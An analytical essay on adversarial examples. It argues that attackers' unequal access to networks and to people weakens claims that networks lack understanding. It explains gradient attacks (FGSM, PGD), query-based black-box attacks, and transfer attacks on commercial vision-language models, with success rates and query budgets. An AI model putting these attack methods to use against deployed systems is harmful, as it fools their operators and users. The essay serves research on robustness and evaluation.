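# Attacker access in comparisons of human and machine vulnerability to adversarial attack

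## What does an attacker's access have to do with whether machines understand?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a system give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are pictures altered to fool a neural network, a program of many simple units whose connection strengths, called weights, come from training on examples. The network labels a photograph correctly, but after an attacker changes the photograph by an amount no viewer would notice, the network gives it an absurd label. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, date the study of such attacks on image-classifying networks to 2013 and cite a count of more than eight thousand papers on adversarial machine learning between 2018 and the end of 2023.

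Security engineers worry about adversarial examples for practical reasons. For example, a sticker can make an automated car misread a stop sign. Some computer scientists and philosophers take adversarial examples as evidence that neural networks do not understand what they classify. The strength of that evidence depends partly on attacker access, which is what the attacker knows about the target and can do to it. Attackers of networks usually have more access than anyone has ever had to a person.

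The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image-classifying network called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved every value in the image up or down by the same tiny amount. They chose each direction using the network's gradient, which lists, for every value in the image, how the network's error would change if that value rose slightly. GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

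The added pattern is called the perturbation, and it has two common measures of size. One is the most that any colour value may change, counted in steps out of 255 because ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The other is the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. The two can differ widely. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. If an attacker changes every value by one step, the largest change is 1 and the total length is about 388. If the attacker changes a single value by 100 steps, both measures are 100.

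The panda perturbation is smaller than one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary 8-bit image. In KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow points out that he and his colleagues added it to the high-precision numbers that the network takes as input, and that it leaves the 8-bit version of the picture unchanged. Saving the altered panda as a normal image file would therefore restore the original photograph.

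The comparison also needs a definition of a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) compare the system's answer with the label that people gave the unaltered image, assuming that a small perturbation does not change what the picture shows. They reject two common requirements: that an adversarial example be imperceptible, and that it draw an answer different from a person's. Either requirement would rule out adversarial examples for humans by definition.

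### Levels of access

Attackers get the most from a target when they have its weights, because they can then run their own copy and compute its gradient for any image as often as they like, without the owner noticing. An attack computed from the target's own weights and gradients is a white-box attack. For an image of 150,528 values, each gradient has one number for every value the attacker might change. Boytsov and colleagues note that if a network makes random choices while it runs, even an attacker with the weights can't know those choices in advance.

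An attacker without the weights may still be able to query the target, showing it one input and receiving one answer each time. The most informative answer is a full set of probability scores. A network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, can return 1,000 scores per query. Scores let an attacker learn from changes too small to alter the predicted label. If darkening a corner of the panda picture lowers the "panda" score from 0.58 to 0.57, the attacker knows that the change helped.

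Many systems return only one label. A label chosen from 1,000 carries at most about ten bits of information, and it doesn't change until the attacker has pushed the image across the boundary between two labels. People who name what they see in a picture also give only a label.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker has no contact with the target before the attack. The attacker can still attempt a transfer attack, which means designing an image against a surrogate, a system whose internals the attacker does have, and then trying it on the target. Transfer attacks work surprisingly well between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues report that networks with different designs, or with different training images, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

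Researchers use "black-box attack" for any attack with less than white-box access. Boytsov and colleagues use it for attacks in which the attacker sees the model's probability scores, while Elsayed and colleagues use it for attacks that transfer to a model whose design and weights the attacker never sees. A reader who knows only that an attack was black-box cannot tell whether the attacker received a thousand scores per query or nothing.

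Access also includes what an attacker may do. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists an attacker's capabilities, including query access, separately from the attacker's knowledge. The number of tries and the freedom to start afresh after each one are also capabilities. Neural networks make starting afresh unusually easy. François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, explains in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that training fixes a model's parameters, which the model then uses unchanged on new inputs. Such a network does not change between tries and keeps no memory of them. An attacker can show it ten thousand slightly different versions of the same panda, and it will treat the last as it would have if that version had come first.

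### The argument

The case against machine understanding runs as follows.

1. Tiny changes to an image fool neural networks.
2. Tiny changes to an image do not fool people.
3. Tiny changes to an image would not fool anyone, or anything, that understood what the pictured thing is.

Therefore neural networks do not understand what they classify.

Several authors infer from networks' adversarial vulnerability that they do not understand, though few set the argument out in this form. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the inference explicitly in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She considers it clear from networks' unhumanlike errors and vulnerability to adversarial perturbations that they do not understand their data, "at least not in the human sense", but leaves open whether larger networks and more training data could change that. In a 2017 blog post, *The limitations of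 deep learning*, Chollet draws the same conclusion from the panda example, though he relies more on the argument that networks have no bodily experience to connect to their labels.

Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) give the philosophical version in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* They argue that because people can see that the altered photograph still shows a panda and the network cannot, the network has learned spurious correlations without learning what being a panda means. They grant that training can make networks more resistant to such attacks. But they would still deny that a resistant network understands, because on their view it would perceive nothing, so the panda example illustrates their conclusion without being their reason for it.

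They also mistakenly describe the perturbation as white noise, which is random. Goodfellow and colleagues computed each value of the perturbation from the network's own gradient, and they argue that random noise of the same size would in many cases have essentially no effect. Calling the perturbation white noise leaves out the attacker and the access that made the attack possible.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers fooled by adversarial examples have not learned the true underlying concepts and have built a "Potemkin village". But later in the same paper they called criticism of deep networks for this vulnerability "somewhat misguided", since a deep network can at least represent a function that resists adversarial changes. The problem, in their view, is that ordinary training does not require the network to learn one.

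### Where access enters

Premise 1 holds for ordinary networks regardless of the attacker's access. Some attackers needed the gradients and others did not, but the networks gave wrong answers in both cases.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone, but premise 2 supports premise 3. People are the only creatures that everyone agrees understand what a panda is, and their apparent immunity is the main reason to think that understanding protects against tiny changes. If people turned out to be vulnerable too, premise 3 would lose that support, because they would be fooled and would still understand.

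Much therefore depends on what "do not fool people" means. It can mean that the altered images that fool networks do not fool people, or that no change of that size would fool people, whoever designed it and by whatever method. The argument works only if the wider claim is true. If some other tiny change, designed for human eyes, would make a person see a gibbon, then understanding does not protect against tiny changes, and it is irrelevant that the GoogLeNet panda does not make people see one.

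Most of the evidence bears on the narrower claim. *Spartan Networks* (2018) comes close to stating the argument in premises, and its premise about humans is that people, given enough time, can still classify the samples that adversaries generate. But those adversaries were attacking networks, not people. The panda picture is an even weaker test, because an ordinary copy of the altered picture is identical to the original.

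Some versions of the argument build premise 2, the human premise, into the definition of an adversarial example. Mitchell describes adversarial perturbations as changes "either imperceptible or irrelevant to humans" that make the system err. Under that definition, no evidence could count against the premise, a problem Elsayed and colleagues warn about. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) come closer to the wider claim, and on empirical grounds. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, they write that no adversarial examples are known for the human visual system, while networks are known to be vulnerable. But how strongly this supports the claim depends on how hard people have looked for such examples, and with what tools.

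The access used to find adversarial examples for networks differs in three ways from any access anyone has had to a person.

- **Gradients.** The attacker of a network can compute which way to move every pixel. A brain offers no such readout, and Elsayed and colleagues note that without similar access to it, the usual methods do not seem applicable to people.
- **Number of tries.** A network answers queries for as long as someone pays for the computing. A person gets tired or bored, and goes home.
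- **Memory of earlier tries.** A frozen network meets each altered panda as if it were the first. A person who has just looked at forty nearly identical pandas remembers them, may guess what the experimenter is after, and cannot be reset.

Without all three advantages, an attacker can only transfer attacks from a machine surrogate, which is the lowest level of access. People who test networks would not accept a failed transfer attack as proof of resistance. If images designed against one network failed to fool another, a researcher would learn that the two networks don't share those particular mistakes, and would then attack the second network directly. Boytsov and colleagues argue that demonstrating a model's robustness requires attacks designed with complete knowledge of the model. Premise 2 relies on far weaker evidence that people are robust.

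People can recognise pandas in fog, in newsprint and on cheap screens, but this doesn't show that their perception would withstand an adversarial attack. *Spartan Networks* notes that neural networks also almost always classify samples correctly when no adversary has generated them. Someone who had watched a network only on everyday photographs would have judged it robust too.

Optical illusions show that pictures can mislead people, but not that people are vulnerable to the small changes that fool machines. As Elsayed and colleagues observe, illusions generally do not resemble small perturbations of natural images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that people craft illusions by hand, while algorithms generate adversarial examples against a particular model. Because people find illusions without gradients, they are little evidence of what a better-equipped attacker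 could do to human vision with pixel changes of one or two steps out of 255.

So the three differences leave premise 2 untested in the form the argument needs, but they do not show it to be false. Human vision may really resist every tiny change, in which case even an attacker with a complete map of the brain and unlimited tries would fail. The narrower finding also has some value. Images that fool one network often fool others, but under normal viewing they do not seem to fool people, which suggests that human vision does not share the networks' particular errors. Goodfellow lists the idea that human brains make similar mistakes among the misconceptions about adversarial examples. *Spartan Networks* concludes only that networks and people rely on different features of an image, and the existing evidence is about the right kind to support that.

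Unequal access also does not explain the whole gap between human and machine vulnerability. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, points out that attackers can make adversarial examples without "god's-eye" access to a network's parameters or training data. Networks would still look fragile if attackers had no access to gradients. Buckner objects that critics have been much less sceptical of the human standard than of the machine. He compares the situation with older research that tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, and then attributed the difference in scores to species. Because the conditions were unequal, the scores cannot show whether chimpanzees are as clever as children.

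To be testable, premise 2 would have to specify a perturbation size, a level of access, and how many tries the attacker may make on one viewer. For example, an ordinary laboratory can check the claim that "people are not fooled by changes of up to two steps out of 255, designed on a surrogate and shown once." No laboratory can yet check the same claim for an attacker who has the viewer's own gradients.

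## How much does an attacker gain from the network's gradients?

In an image with 150,528 values, a change that follows the network's gradient can shift a classifier's score several hundred times as far as a random change of the same size.

### How a gradient attack works

The attacker first needs a number that measures how wrong the network is. Engineers already use such a number in training and call it the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is

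L(x, y) = −ln p(y | x)

Here x is the image, written as a list of values between 0 and 1, y is the correct label, and p(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to that label. GoogLeNet gave "panda" a probability of 0.577, which makes the loss 0.55. If the probability fell to 0.01, the loss would rise to 4.6.

In training, a program computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written g below. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so finding the derivatives in all 150,528 directions takes about as much work as a few ordinary classifications.

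For a small change δ to an image of d values, the gradient predicts the new loss:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_d δ_d

Suppose the attacker may move each value by at most ε. The sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, because every product is then positive and as big as the limit allows. This is the one-step method, or fast gradient sign method, with which Goodfellow and colleagues turned the panda into a gibbon:

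x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The method ignores how large each gᵢ is, because changing an unimportant value by ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the limit is instead on the total length of the change, the attacker does better to change each value in proportion to its gradient.

The prediction is accurate only close to the original image, because a network's loss curves as the image changes. Attackers therefore take many short steps of size α and recompute the gradient after each one. After every step they also apply a projection, Π, which moves any value that has strayed beyond the limit back to the nearest allowed value:

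xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

Researchers call this projected gradient descent, although the attacker is increasing the loss. Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attacker can change it by at most 4, moving by 1 each time. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 101, 102, 103 and 104. The next move would take it to 105, but the projection returns it to 104. If the gradient then changes sign, the value goes to 103.

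The method does not need a list of labels. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) ran 50 rounds of it against vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The vision encoder in such a model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and they replaced the loss with the distance between two of these lists. To make a model describe a tank as an ambulance, they moved the tank picture's numbers towards those of an ambulance picture. To spoil a description without choosing a new one, they moved the numbers away from their starting values. This second distance and its gradient are both zero at the start, which gives the attacker no direction to follow, so they began from a copy of the picture with added noise of about a millionth of the pixel range.

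### What the direction is worth

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 values in an image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, sums the products, and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, so the attacker knows in advance the best direction in which to change any image.

If the attacker moves every value by 4/255 against the sign of its weight, every change lowers the score, which falls by 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 23.6. If the attacker chooses each direction by tossing a coin, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is √150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 0.06. Both patterns change every value by the same amount, but the first shifts the score √150,528 times as far, or about 388 times.

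| What the attacker does | Shift in the score |
|---|---|
| Gets every direction right | 23.6 |
| Gets 60% of directions right | 4.7 |
| Gets 51% of directions right | 0.47 |
| Tries a million random patterns and keeps the best | about 0.3 |
| Tries one random pattern | about 0.06 |

An attacker who gets 51% of the directions right, barely better than guessing, beats the best of a million random patterns. An attacker can therefore gain more from a poor surrogate than from a great deal of random testing.

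Now suppose a laboratory adds random static of four steps to ten thousand photographs of pandas, and no viewer reports a gibbon. If panda photographs typically score +5 on the adding classifier, it would give the same result, since random static moves the score by a few tenths at most. But an aligned change of the same size would lower a score of +5 to −18.6. If pandas scored +50 instead, no change of four steps could fool the classifier. The classifier would pass the static test in both cases, so the test doesn't show whether an aligned change could fool it. For the same reason, the test doesn't show how a person would respond in the worst case.

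The factor of 388 is the most that knowing the signs can give on an image of this size, and it requires weights of equal magnitude. If the weights followed a bell curve, the factor would be about 310. If the score depended on only 100 of the values, it would be at most 10. Nobody knows how a person's judgement depends on the individual values of a picture, so the equivalent factor for a human viewer cannot be calculated.

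Something like the same arithmetic holds for some real networks, though they do more than add. In an adding classifier with random weights, the nearest image on the other side of the boundary typically lies at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the total length of the image and d is the number of values in it. For 150,528 values, that is about 1/388 of the image's length. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a change of about this size can also alter the answer of a convolutional network, a standard design for images, when its weights are random. For any given image, a single gradient step finds such a change with a probability of at least 95%. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers, limited width and smooth internal functions, which excludes the most common kind of function. It concerns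 untrained networks, but it shows that a network can be vulnerable to a tiny aligned change without having learned anything wrong from its training images.

### How robust classifiers are now

The main defence against gradient attacks is to train on them. In adversarial training, a program attacks each training image and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked version correctly. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, credits Madry and colleagues with formulating this as two nested problems:

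min over the weights of the average of [ max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The attacker's inner problem is to find the worst allowed change to each image, and the trainer's outer problem is to find the weights that make those changes least harmful on average.

Testers then report the network's robust accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the limit. They cannot try every change, so they run strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist.

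The choice of attack makes a large difference to measured robustness. One defended network in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) correctly labelled 86.4% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Its accuracy fell to 60.4% under the one-step attack, 52.7% under 20 steps, 51.1% under 100 steps and 48.1% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A tester who stopped after one step would have overestimated the network's robustness by about 12 points.

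Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack follow gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's output scores. It is included because a defence can make gradients useless without making the network robust: inputs that the network misclassifies are still as close as before, but the gradient no longer points towards them. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who assembled AutoAttack, re-tested more than fifty defended networks with it and found that nearly all the published robust accuracies were too high. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, listed four defended networks in late 2020 with robust accuracy below 2%. Failed attacks on people are similarly ambiguous, since the person may be robust or the attacker may only have lacked a gradient to follow.

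*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the RobustBench figures as of July 2026. The most robust ImageNet classifier on the list labelled 78.80% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.12% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4 steps out of 255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under attack with changes of up to 8 steps. The newest network on the list dates from 2024, so a better one may exist elsewhere. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack was 65.87%, and an ordinary network scored 0.00%.

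So the attacks turned about one in five of the best classifiers' correct answers into wrong ones, and all of an ordinary network's. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, however, Bunzel found that networks adversarially trained for this kind of robustness were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

A network that resists small changes may still sort pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which kept 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between those answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because every choice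 matched one of the two classifiers. A more informative comparison used seventeen other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Models that describe pictures

RobustBench covers classifiers, so the evidence on vision-language models comes from separate experiments, mostly with larger changes to the image. Zini and colleagues attacked four open-weight models, allowing changes of up to 5% of the pixel range, or about 13 steps out of 255. A separate language model judged that the new description no longer matched the original in 93.0% to 99.8% of cases. Attacks meant to make the model describe a particular other picture succeeded much less often, from 2.0% of the time for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41.2% for Granite-Vision.

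Companies do not release the weights of their commercial models, so attackers have to compute gradients on other models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used eight open vision encoders to compute changes of at most 16 steps out of 255. To find where a change would matter most, they also covered up parts of each picture and asked an open vision-language model to describe the rest. They then tested the altered pictures on three commercial models, which they had not queried while making the pictures. On 100 pairs of pictures, the attack succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they probed the target model itself instead, using 121 queries per picture, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

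Their standard of success was lenient, requiring a similarity score of only 0.3 between the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture. When they instead required the description to contain all three of the target's keywords, the success rates without queries were 19%, 16% and 10%. The results were also weaker for smaller changes to the picture.

Other transfer attacks do much worse on recent models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that one method fooled the two smallest GPT-4.1 models about 69% of the time, but GPT-5 Nano only 33% and GPT-5 Mini 47%. The test was whether the model could still tell that a picture and a text matched. The choice of attack mattered even more against a single commercial model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that an earlier transfer method succeeded against GPT-5 in 96% of cases but against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 9%. Their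 own method succeeded against the same Claude model in 64% of cases, so testing with only the earlier method would have made the model look robust.

### Why wrong answers lie so close

The adding classifier is easy to fool because everything on one side of a flat boundary counts as a panda, and that region extends in all 150,528 directions. Salvatore and colleagues argue that something similar is true of real networks. For each class c, they consider the set of all images to which the network gives that label with high confidence:

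{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

They then estimate the set's dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its members vary. To collect members, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% sure of the class. Their main measure compares the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the collected images along their principal directions:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

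If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the formula gives k.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072. For CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, it was about 135,000 out of 150,528. The result was just as high for images that CLIP matched to a string of gibberish. Photographs of a single kind of thing gave about 10 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and about 20 for larger pictures.

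The more dimensions a set has, the closer it tends to be to a random point. A random point in a room is probably some way from a thread stretched across it, but never far from a mist that fills the room. The researchers calculate this effect for a randomly positioned ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D = 3,072. When d is small, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about 500, almost as large as that between two random images. When d is close to D, it falls to about 50. So if a network's "cat" set has close to D dimensions, any picture of a dog is very close to an image the network would call a cat, and a gradient attack finds that image.

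The researchers tested this on 18 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had sets of lower dimension, and random images lay further from those sets. Even the most robust network's sets had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for photographs. Most of the images the researchers collected looked like noise, but for the most robust networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional sets produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer. The evidence is a correlation across networks, so it doesn't show whether lowering the dimension would by itself make a network robust.

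The account takes human robustness as given. Salvatore and colleagues write that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision or, more weakly, that the changes which fool networks do not fool people. Only the weaker statement rests on tests of people. They also measured the two sides differently. They searched from noise for anything the network would accept as a cat, but for people they used collections of photographs, which are only a small part of what people would accept. People also recognise a cat in a drawing, or in a photograph covered with static, and static can vary in all 150,528 directions. So 20 is probably too low a figure for the human set, by an unknown amount. The two sets clearly differ, since people do not see cats in the noise images that the networks accept. But a collection of photographs cannot show whether something people would call a cat lies within four steps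 of an ordinary photograph of a dog.

### Whether real attackers use gradients

In the 2022 position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, the security researcher Giovanni Apruzzese and co-authors argue that people who attack machine learning systems in practice use simple tactics, and that researchers have spent much of their effort on attacks that practitioners rarely meet. If they are right, a classifier's score under AutoAttack is a poor guide to how often criminals will fool it.

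More recent work shows that gradients have become easier to get. Zini and colleagues call white-box access realistic because many competitive vision-language models are public. Their attack needs only the vision encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the weights in the models they tested, and it ran on a single graphics processor. Companies also reuse encoders. The 3-billion and 72-billion-weight versions of Qwen share one, so an attacker could in principle prepare an image on the small version and use it against the large one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results suggest that an attacker with gradients from open models may be able to attack a closed one too. But these are researchers' demonstrations of what an attacker could do, and Apruzzese and his co-authors may still be right about what attackers usually do.

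Gradient attacks are useful for comparing networks with people because they come closest to finding the worst change of a given size, which random testing almost never finds. Which method criminals prefer matters little for this comparison.

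## How many tries does an attack need without gradients, and how many can a person give?

An experimenter trying to fool a person has no gradients to use, so they have to show pictures and record the answers. Attackers face the same restriction with networks whose weights are private. Reported attacks on such networks need from one query to several million per image, depending on what the target returns and what the attacker wants. Multiplying these counts by the time a person takes to answer shows which attacks anyone could try on a human viewer.

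### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose a network returns a probability for each label, and the attacker wants it to answer y. The attacker can measure one entry of the gradient by raising a single value of the image slightly, querying, lowering it by the same amount and querying again:

gᵢ ≈ [P(y | x + h·eᵢ) − P(y | x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here h is a small number, and eᵢ is a pattern with 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. This finite difference uses two queries per value. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three color values each, so one gradient requires 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries. An attacker with the weights gets the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

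Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change every value at once instead. They draw patterns u₁ … uₙ of random numbers from a bell curve, add and subtract each pattern, and compute

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ uᵢ · [P(y | x + σuᵢ) − P(y | x − σuᵢ)]

If adding a pattern raises the score more than subtracting it does, the pattern gets a positive weight in the gradient estimate. The researchers used 50 noisy copies of the image per estimate and set the noise scale σ to a thousandth of the pixel range, or about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale. They then took a projected gradient step, as a white-box attacker would, and estimated again.

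Each estimate is only slightly better than guessing. For a classifier that only adds, like the one in the previous section but with 299 by 299 pixels, an estimate from 50 copies would get the direction right for about 50.4% of the values. But the errors in separate estimates partly cancel, so if the gradient never changed, 230 estimates together would get about 56% of the directions right. That is enough to move the score much further than random static can.

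Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to about 13 steps. The attacks were targeted, meaning the network had to give a particular wrong label, which was chosen at random for each photograph. This is harder than causing any wrong answer. The attacks succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 estimates. When the network returned only its top label and that label's probability, the success rate was 93.6% and the median was 49,624 queries. With a method for this kind of limited output, they made Google's commercial image-labelling service label a photograph of skiers as a dog with 91% confidence, though they needed changes of up to about 25 steps.

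AutoAttack's score-based method, the Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), searches at random instead of estimating a gradient. The attacker first covers the image with faint vertical stripes, then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, shifts each of its colours to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change only if it makes the right label less likely. The squares start at 5% of the image's area and shrink as the attack goes on.

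The attack took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, three standard ImageNet networks. Changes were limited to about 13 steps, and any wrong label counted as a success. An earlier score-based method needed 957, 727 and 394 queries respectively. On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the stripes alone caused a wrong label at least half the time.

Stripes and squares work well because the attacker knows what kind of network the target is. Convolutional networks respond strongly to fine stripes, and they process images through small square windows, so a square patch fills more of these windows than scattered pixels do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels but scattered them randomly, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. The low counts also come from undefended networks. Against an adversarially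 trained network that reads handwritten digits, they ran the attack 50 times per image with 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image, to come within 0.12 points of the best white-box result.

### Attacks that need only labels

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Inception v3 when it returned only labels, as a person does. To get a score from the labels, they added faint random noise to an image 50 times and counted how often the network still gave the label they wanted. An image deep inside the "dog" region keeps its label under noise, while one near the edge often loses it, so the count behaves like a probability. The attack succeeded on 90 of 100 images, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries because every noisy copy in the gradient estimate now needed 50 queries.

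The Boundary Attack, described in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), works in the opposite direction. To attack a picture of a cat, it starts with an image the network doesn't label as a cat, such as pure noise or a photograph of a Dalmatian, and moves it towards the cat picture. At each step it moves the image sideways at random, keeping its distance from the cat picture, and queries the network. If the answer is still wrong, it moves the image slightly closer and queries again. It keeps only moves that leave the answer wrong, and adjusts the step size so that about half of the sideways moves succeed.

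In the Dalmatian example, after about 10,000 queries, people clearly saw a cat but the network still answered "Dalmatian". Running the attack until it stopped improving took about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50. The final changes were about as small as those from attacks that use gradients, such as DeepFool, which needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

The Boundary Attack gets little from the moves it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected moves too. They first halve the distance between a wrongly labelled image and the original again and again, until they have an image almost exactly on the boundary between the two answers. There they add B small random patterns u₁ … u_B, one at a time, and average them according to the answers:

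direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

The number φ is +1 if the network gives the wrong answer and −1 if it gives the right one. The attacker takes a step in this direction, returns to the boundary and starts again, using 100 patterns in the first round and more in later rounds.

On the boundary, a label gives an attacker nearly as much information as a score. For a classifier that adds 150,528 values, 100 exact scores would give the right direction for about 51.0% of them, and 100 labels for about 50.8%. The labels are enough to move the score by about 0.4 with a change of four steps, which is more than the best of a million random patterns achieved in the previous section.

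Chen and colleagues tested the method against ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the largest change to any pixel value. When any wrong answer was allowed, the median was about 15 steps after 1,000 queries, 4 after 5,000 and 2 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's median after 1,000 queries was 67 steps. Targeted attacks were much harder, with a median of about 23 steps even after 20,000 queries.

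Researchers are still trying to reduce these numbers. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, consider attackers who give some queries more weight than others, as they might if a service suspended users whose pictures it flagged. By balancing the two kinds of query, they lowered the weighted total by up to 40% in some settings. *GuidedRay* (2026) and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also propose attacks that use labels alone. Some of the lowest recent counts, such as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's 121 queries per picture, come from attackers who combine queries with surrogates.

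### The same budgets for a person

If a person takes 3 seconds to look at a picture and answer, 10,000 queries take about 8 hours and a million take about 35 days without a break.

| Attack on a network | What the target returns | Queries per image | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ResNet-50, any wrong label | All scores | 73 (average) | 4 minutes |
| HopSkipJump, ResNet-50, any wrong label, change of 15 steps | Label | 1,000 | 50 minutes |
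| HopSkipJump, ResNet-50, any wrong label, change of 2 steps | Label | 20,000 | 17 hours |
| Gradient estimate, Inception v3, chosen label | All scores | 11,550 (median) | 10 hours |
| Gradient estimate, Inception v3, chosen label | Top label and its score | 49,624 (median) | 41 hours |
| Boundary Attack, ResNet-50, any wrong label, until it stops improving | Label | 1.2 million (average) | 42 days |
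| Gradient estimate, Inception v3, chosen label | Label | 2.7 million (median) | 94 days |

A patient volunteer could answer the queries in the first two rows in an hour, and those in the next two over several days. Query count alone therefore doesn't rule out attacking a person with the methods that need fewer queries.

Three seconds per answer is fairly optimistic. In the online experiment by Reznik and colleagues, each participant gave 203 answers in a session of about 20 minutes, or one every 6 seconds. The session included instructions and practice, and participants also rated their confidence. The researchers treated answers in under a second as a possible sign that someone was not trying. At 6 seconds per answer, every time in the table doubles.

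Money is less of a problem than speed. Reznik and colleagues paid people $12 an hour, which comes to one cent for a 3-second answer, or $10,000 for a million. When Ilyas and colleagues wrote their paper, one commercial image service charged about $2,400 for a million queries, so people cost about four times as much. The difference in speed is larger. Chen and colleagues reported that Google's service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, while a person answering every 3 seconds gives 20.

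An experimenter can save time by dividing the queries among many people, but then the target is no longer one system. The viewers have different eyes and habits, so the experimenter is searching for a change that works on most of them and could miss one that would fool a particular viewer every time. An attacker who spread queries over a thousand separately trained networks would have the same problem, but attackers don't normally do this.

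Many of the network queries would also be useless on a person. For an image at a total distance of 10 from the original, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a pattern that changes a typical value by less than a ten-thousandth of one step out of 255. An ordinary screen can't display that, so the viewer would see the same picture every time. The noise that Ilyas and colleagues added is also smaller than one step for most values. A network that takes high-precision numbers responds to such differences, as GoogLeNet did to the panda perturbation. An experimenter working with people needs patterns that change values by at least one step, and probably by many steps.

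### Noise in human answers

Unlike most frozen networks, a person may call the same ambiguous picture "cat" now and "dog" a minute later. An experimenter can still get a graded score out of such answers by showing the picture many times and recording the choice rate, the share of answers that are "dog". People supply for free the randomness that Ilyas and colleagues had to add to their images. The choice rate is imprecise, though, and its standard error after n answers is

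√(p(1 − p) / n)

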